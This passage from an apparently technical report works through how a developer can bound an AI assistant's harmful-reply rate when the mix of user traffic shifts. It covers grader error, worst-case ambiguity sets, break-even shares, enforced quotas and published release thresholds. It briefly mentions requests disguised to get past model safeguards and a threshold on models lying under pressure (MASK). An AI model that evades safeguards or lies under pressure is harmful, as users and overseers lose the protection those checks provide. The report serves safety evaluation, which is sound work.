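Feng and colleagues test whether the failure rate is below a threshold, accounting for uncertainty about both of the grader's error rates. They derive when this test works better than using the human labels alone. If the failure rate and the threshold are both 10 per million and the TPR is 90%, the FPR must be below about 7 per million. They warn that their normal approximations may be less precise for rare failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human and automated labels by maximum likelihood and restricts the grader's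 error rates to plausible ranges. For failures this rare, the range for the FPR would have to be only a few per million wide to help much.

A more practical approach is to have people check every flagged reply, which in the example means reading about 1,000 replies for each million tests. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false positives, but the developer still has to allow for failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches a fraction TPR_k of the failures in category k, the n_k tests in that category count as only n_k × TPR_k tests. A grader that caught half of chemistry failures would double the joint bound over all mixes from 600 to 1,200 per million.

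To estimate the TPR, the developer runs the grader on a set of known failures. Suppose the grader catches all 30 of them. If the developer allows an error probability of 2.5% for the TPR and 2.5% for the test results, the lower limit on the TPR is 88%, and the bound at the reference mix rises from 3.0 to 4.2 per million. This assumes that the 30 failures resemble those in the tests. When real failures are rare, the developer may have to create the examples deliberately, and those may be easier for the grader to catch.

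A grader's accuracy can vary widely between kinds of request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with human labels on 6,642 replies that four language models gave to harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past the models' safeguards. One grader had already flagged all of these replies, but people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than chance, and accuracy varied by subject, model and type of disguise. These results are worse than they would be for ordinary traffic, because the sample excluded replies that the first grader had rated harmless.

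The paper corrects a flagged rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the fraction of flags that are real failures. But precision changes with the mix, even if the grader's error rates within each category stay the same. In the example, about one flag in 11,000 is real among everyday questions, and about one in 6.6 is real among chemistry questions. So a developer who measures precision at the reference mix and still uses that figure after a surge in chemistry questions would underestimate failures.

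Requiring two graders to agree helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Two independent graders, each with an FPR of 0.1%, would both flag only one in a million acceptable replies. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders tend to make the same mistakes. When all the other graders misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually did too.

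## Deciding whether the bound is tight enough to use

In the running example, the worst-case rate ranges from 3.3 to 200 per million depending on the ambiguity set, and the highest acceptable rate is 10 per million.

| Ambiguity set | Chemistry's share in the worst mix | Worst-case rate (per million) | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 on every share ratio | 1% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Chi-square 0.040 | 1.9% | 4.5 | Yes |
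| Limits on chemistry (2%), health plus chemistry (8%) and coding (30%) | 2% | 5.0 | Yes |
| KL 0.021 | 2.6% | 5.8 | Yes |
| Cap of 8 on every share ratio | 4% | 12.2 | No |
| Transport budget 0.07 | 6.3% | 12.7 | No |
| Total variation 0.07 | 7.5% | 15.7 | No |
| Every mix | 100% | 200 | No |

The chi-square, KL and total variation radii all describe the same change in Claude.ai's traffic, but the resulting bound meets the release limit for only two of the three. The results differ mainly because the sets allow different shares of chemistry traffic. All eight figures also treat the category failure rates as known, so allowing for test error would push some of the passing results over the limit.

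### Choosing the set before seeing the failure rates

Someone who wants to release the assistant could pick the chi-square ball, and someone who opposes release could pick total variation, both citing the same evidence about traffic. The developer therefore has to choose the categories, the type of set and its size before seeing the measured failure rates. The developer can do this because those choices depend on traffic logs and outside knowledge, not on graded test results. A written plan should record them, along with the highest acceptable failure rate and the allowance for test error. OpenAI took a similar precaution for GPT-5.4 by registering predicted failure rates in advance, though it did not register a set of traffic mixes.

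A developer usually knows from earlier versions that chemistry is the most dangerous category. That is a good reason to give chemistry its own share limit, as long as the developer sets the limit before seeing the new results. If new evidence about traffic arrives after the tests, the developer can report results for both the old and new sets and give the reason for the change.

### The break-even size

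The developer can also reverse the question and ask how far the mix would have to move before the overall failure rate reached 10 per million. The answer is the *break-even size* of the ambiguity set. The certificate that Li, Namkoong and Xia proposed for subpopulations is one example. For chi-square, setting the worst-case formula equal to the limit and solving for the radius gives

break-even radius = ((limit − reference rate) / σ)² = (8.29 / 14.2)² = 0.34

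This is about 8.6 times the observed Claude.ai change. If chemistry alone grows and the other categories shrink in proportion, the other four average 0.714 failures per million, so chemistry's break-even share is

(10 − 0.714) / (200 − 0.714) = 4.7%

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, use the KL version, which they call stability. Its dual formula needs a search over only one number:

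break-even radius = the maximum over t ≥ 0 of [ 10t − ln(the reference average of exp(t × p_k)) ]

Any value of t gives a radius that is safe to use, and the best one, about 0.0114, gives 0.063.

| Measure | Size used earlier | Break-even size | Break-even size divided by size used | Chemistry's share at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.040 | 0.34 | 8.6 | 4.6% |
| KL | 0.021 | 0.063 | 2.9 | 4.6% |
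| Transport | 0.07 | 0.044 | 0.62 | 4.9% |
| Total variation | 0.07 | 0.041 | 0.59 | 4.6% |

The four measures give different limits on how far the traffic mix can shift before break-even, but nearly the same limit on chemistry's share. Unlike a chi-square of 0.34, a 4.6% chemistry share is also something a product manager can discuss. ChatGPT's topic changes over one year had a chi-square of 0.30 and a KL of 0.126, just inside the chi-square break-even radius but well outside the KL one. Reporting only one of these radii could therefore be quite misleading.

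Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose a tolerable loss than a plausible size of shift. They compare their method to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which critics suggested that an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, might explain the link. The factor would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to do so. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also describes such measures as more intuitive than a worst case that requires choosing the size of shift in advance. In the running example, the developer needs the limit of 10 anyway, so the break-even calculation removes one arbitrary choice, but someone still has to judge whether the small category could reach 4.7% of traffic. The eightfold tax surge suggests that a ninefold increase isn't absurd.

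### What the break-even size leaves out

The chemistry figure assumes that the other categories keep their relative shares. Chemistry's break-even share falls to 4.4% if health doubles to 9% of traffic, and to 3.1% if health reaches 36%. The figure can also be falsely reassuring if the mix of requests within chemistry changes. If only requests for synthesis procedures grow, they reach the limit at 0.47% of traffic, when chemistry as a whole is still only 0.9%.

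Errors in the failure rates matter even more. If the true chemistry rate is 400 per million instead of 200, the break-even share halves to 2.3%, and the break-even chi-square drops from 0.34 to 0.067. If no chemistry request happens to fail in the tests, chemistry could apparently make up all the traffic without reaching the limit. The joint bound avoids this mistake. After a million failure-free tests that follow the reference mix, it permits a share ratio of at most 10/3, so chemistry could grow only to 1.7%.

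Namkoong and colleagues prove that limits far above the average are inherently hard to check. For losses that follow a gamma distribution, a common model for skewed quantities, the estimation error normally shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Once the limit is more than twice the average, the error shrinks more slowly. At four times the average, it shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The theorem doesn't apply directly to five categories with fixed rates, but the difficulty there has a similar cause, because the answer depends on rare, high-loss cases that the sample barely contains.

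A break-even size also doesn't show how high the failure rate can go beyond it. *Robust satisficing* addresses this by fixing an acceptable loss and measuring how fast the excess can grow with distance from the reference. For the transport distances in the running example, the overall rate is at most 10 + 87 × distance for every mix. At a distance of 0.1, more than twice the break-even size, the rate would still be below 19 per million. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, by Li and colleagues, compares robust satisficing with distributionally robust optimization as training methods and finds that robust satisficing can do better when the direction of a shift is known but its size is badly underestimated.

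### Signs that a bound is too loose

A worst-case rate above the limit may mean that the system is too dangerous, or only that the bound is too loose. Four checks help tell these apart.

A bound higher than the worst-category rate is useless unless the developer deliberately included shifts inside categories. The chi-square ball on individual requests gives a bound of 260 per million, against a worst-category rate of 200. For a fair comparison, both figures need the same allowance for test error.

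**Is the worst mix plausible?** The calculation returns the worst mix along with its failure rate, so people who know the product can judge whether that mix is realistic. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar check for trained models. Its method finds the smallest change to the data distribution that raises the loss to a chosen level. The change can alter the cases themselves, make some cases more common, or both. Two weights set the penalty for each kind of change, and an infinite penalty rules that kind out. The method returns the changed distribution, called the most sensitive distribution, which analysts can inspect for plausibility.

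In the running example, the worst mixes under a cap of 8 and under the transport budget both failed this check because whole categories disappeared. But both worst-case failure rates stayed above the limit when the developer required those categories to keep half their shares. An absurd mix is a reason to recalculate the bound, but the bound may still be high for another reason.

**Would the same set have rejected a system with a good record?** Suppose an earlier assistant had the same five failure rates and averaged about 2 failures per million over a year and a billion requests. Its worst case under the total variation ball would have been 15.7 per million, so it would have been blocked. This is some evidence that the ball is too large, but the year may not have included a surge in chemistry requests. The record also has to be long enough to support a claim that the rate was below 10 per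 million, which takes about 300,000 independent requests without a failure, even for the mix that occurred.

If the bound would be above the limit even with exact measured rates, more tests probably won't help. With chemistry at 4% and one failure each in chemistry and health, the measured rates gave 9.0 per million and the gamma limit gave 39, so the bound is too high because there were too few tests. The total variation result of 15.7 already treats the measured rates as exact, so the developer has to change the set of traffic mixes or the system.

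### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of a high bound | Remedy | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests in the deciding category | Run more tests there | With chemistry at 4%, about 600,000 chemistry tests would bring the upper limit down to about 10 |
| A category that combines very different requests | Split it and limit each part | Limiting procedures to 0.1% and other chemistry to 3.9% gives 2.7 instead of 8.7 |
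| A set that allows implausible growth | Add share limits backed by evidence | If chemistry can grow eightfold but the others can at most double, the rate is 9.3 instead of 12.2 |
| A system that fails too often on plausible traffic | Lower the failure rate in the deciding category | Halving the chemistry rate lowers the total variation result from 15.7 to 8.2 |

The 600,000 tests would produce about 120 chemistry failures, enough to put the 95% limit within about 16% of the measured rate. This assumes that the other four rates are known, so the number of tests actually needed would be somewhat higher. That is a lot of testing to establish a result that passes only narrowly.

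Splitting a category helps only if the developer knows something about how traffic will divide among the parts. Splitting chemistry while keeping the same chi-square radius more than doubles the worst-case rate, as the earlier calculation showed. The gain in the table comes from knowing that procedures will stay below 0.1% of traffic.

Li and colleagues argue in their work on worst-case subpopulations that many ambiguity sets are chosen for mathematical convenience and are hard to interpret, which often makes models overly conservative. This is a reason to choose limits on traffic shares that someone can defend in plain language. But a developer whose bound is too high has a motive to find such limits, so the limits need evidence that would also convince someone with no stake in the release.

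Making the system safer is the most reliable remedy. If the chemistry failure rate fell from 200 to 100 per million, the results would be 8.2 under a cap of 8, 6.5 under the transport budget and 8.2 under total variation. Every set in the opening table except the set of all mixes would then pass, so the developer would no longer have to decide which of the other sets is right.

### Making a share limit true

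A developer can enforce a limit on a category's share of traffic instead of predicting that the share will stay within it. For example, the service could label each request with a classifier and, once chemistry reaches 4% of the day's requests, refuse further chemistry requests until the next day. If the classifier were perfect and the other categories kept their relative shares, the overall failure rate could not exceed 8.7 per million.

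Real classifiers miss some requests, and the missed ones don't count towards the quota. If the classifier recognizes 90% of chemistry requests, the other 10% get through, however many there are. The overall rate then reaches the limit when chemistry makes up 6.7% of the requests people send. If the classifier recognizes 99%, the rate stays within the limit even if every request is about chemistry, because the assistant answers at most 4% + 1% of them. This calculation treats missed requests as ordinary chemistry questions, but people who disguise a request to get past the classifier may well be asking for something worse.

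Per-account limits work mainly against deliberate campaigns. If a service with 100 million monthly requests limits each account to 20 chemistry requests a month, an attacker needs at least 180,000 accounts to add the 3.6 million requests that would raise chemistry's share to 4%. The same limit does little when millions of ordinary users each ask two or three more chemistry questions.

The service can route the extra requests to a more cautious model instead of refusing them, as long as the developer has measured that model's failure rate too. It can also restrict a category to approved users. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok chatbot, describes filters that block answers on narrow topics in biology and chemistry, with possible exceptions for vetted users such as safety auditors and large customers. Its later framework (xAI, 2026) allows it to limit full functionality to trusted parties.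 Users granted such exceptions may send a very different mix of requests from the average, so that group needs its own assessment.

A developer that sells access to other companies can attach the share limit to the permission. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest including a subset on which the model performs badly in a "warning label" for its users. In the running example, the developer could use the label to tell customers that the assessment doesn't cover products where more than 4% of requests are about chemistry.

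### A trigger for a new assessment

Shares that the developer can't control, it can at least measure after release. The trigger has to be below the break-even share, because the developer needs time to react. Suppose that a new assessment takes two weeks and that chemistry is unlikely to more than double in that time. The developer could then start a new assessment when either of these happens:

- Chemistry exceeds 2% of requests on any day.
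- The overall rate calculated from the current shares and the measured failure rates exceeds 5 per million.

With chemistry at 2% and the rest in proportion, the calculated rate is 4.7. The second condition catches combinations that the first would miss, such as chemistry at 1.5% with health at 20%, which gives 5.2. Classifying 10,000 random requests a day is enough. If chemistry's true share is 2%, the daily count would be about 200, and chance would typically shift it by about 14.

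Monitoring each category's share of traffic can't reveal a change within a category. If the developer can recognize requests for procedures, it can set a separate trigger for them at 0.2% of traffic, which corresponds to the same calculated rate of 4.7. Otherwise, the developer has to keep testing samples of recent chemistry requests. Only an enforced limit, not a trigger, can stop a surge that arrives overnight and lasts two days, like the one in tax questions.

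Some events justify a new assessment before any traffic share has changed. OpenAI lists major product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts as reasons why past traffic may not match future use. xAI's 2026 framework lists changes in a model's use that materially increase risk as a possible trigger for new evaluations, but gives no numerical threshold for a material increase.

### Worst cases and likelihood

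Critics often object that worst-case rates ignore how likely each mix is. A mix with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring counts as much as next month's most probable mix if both are in the set. These critics would instead put a probability distribution over mixes and calculate the expected failure rate or the probability of exceeding the limit.

Because the overall rate is linear in the mix, the expected rate equals the rate at the average mix. A developer who cares only about the expected number of failures therefore needs only the average share of each type of traffic. The spread of the distribution over mixes matters only for the chance that the rate exceeds the limit.

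Suppose that only chemistry's share is uncertain and the other categories adjust in proportion. The first two beliefs below use a lognormal distribution for chemistry's growth factor, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is no growth.

| Belief about chemistry traffic | Expected rate (per million) | Probability of exceeding 10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exceeds eightfold with probability 1 in 100 | 2.2 | 0.6% |
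| Growth exceeds eightfold with probability 1 in 20 | 2.9 | 3.9% |
| 99% chance of no change, 1% chance of a campaign that raises chemistry to 10% | 1.9 | 1% |
| Worst case with chemistry capped at 4% | 8.7 | Not defined |

In each of the first three lines, the expected rate is less than a third of the limit. The worst-case rate is three to five times higher, and a developer who relied on it could delay a useful product because of traffic that will probably never arrive.

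One argument for using the worst case is that the distribution is itself uncertain. The chance of exceeding the limit is six times as high under the second belief as under the first, and no available traffic history is long enough for a developer to determine which belief is right. The third belief has the lowest expected failure rate of the three but a higher chance of exceeding the limit than the first, so the ranking depends on which of these two measures the developer cares about.

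The reply is a strong objection to precise probabilities, but it also applies to the cap. Choosing a 4% cap means treating 3.9% as fully possible and 4.1% as impossible, a cruder belief than any in the table. The cap is easier to defend only when something enforces it. The expected rate is probably the better guide for forecasting total harm, but the worst case is better for promising that the failure rate will stay below 10, because that promise has to hold in bad months too.

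One compromise is for the developer to take a set of distributions and report the highest result, here an expected rate of 2.9 and a 3.9% chance of exceeding the limit. Another follows Li and colleagues' work on subpopulations, which extends their measure by making the subpopulation size random. In the running example, equal weights on caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give an average worst-case rate of 5.9 per million. The developer then has to defend the weights, but the result doesn't depend on a single cap.

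### Limits in actual release decisions

xAI has published numerical limits on failure rates. Its framework of December 2025 set two conditions for deployment: a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, and it must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Both rates come from fixed sets of questions, so they don't depend on users' traffic. The first resembles a limit on the failure rate of a single category. If restricted queries made up 0.05% of traffic, as procedures do in the running example, an answer rate of 1 in 20 would by itself add 25 failures per million to the overall rate.

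*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post about an earlier framework with the same two limits, calls those limits near-meaningless and says meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also objects to the explanation that MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, raised no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. That explanation relies on the traffic mix but includes no bound, and the stated limit made no exception for how people use a model. The xAI framework that took effect in June 2026 requires acceptable risk with a safety margin but gives no numbers.

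Most other developers set thresholds for what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they share capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risk without new safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, but the announcement doesn't specify a rate for this. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has since begun to revise the framework.

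OpenAI uses failure rates in release decisions, but it states no rate at which it would hold a model back. It says that its simulated deployments have informed these decisions and that it also uses a set of deliberately challenging prompts for them. It warns, however, that occasional large errors make the simulations less trustworthy for this purpose. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that when OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope. She gave no figure for the bar in that account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before each stage of development and deployment, also in qualitative terms.

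None of these documents uses a worst-case rate over traffic mixes, and no developer appears to have published a release decision based on one. This may be partly because the policies concern catastrophic misuse, where a determined attacker chooses the requests and the average over all users hardly matters.

It is less clear whether any regulator sets a numerical limit on failure rates. California's law on frontier AI, as quoted in xAI's 2025 framework, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its probability, so a developer applying the calculations above would have to choose its own maximum acceptable failure rate.
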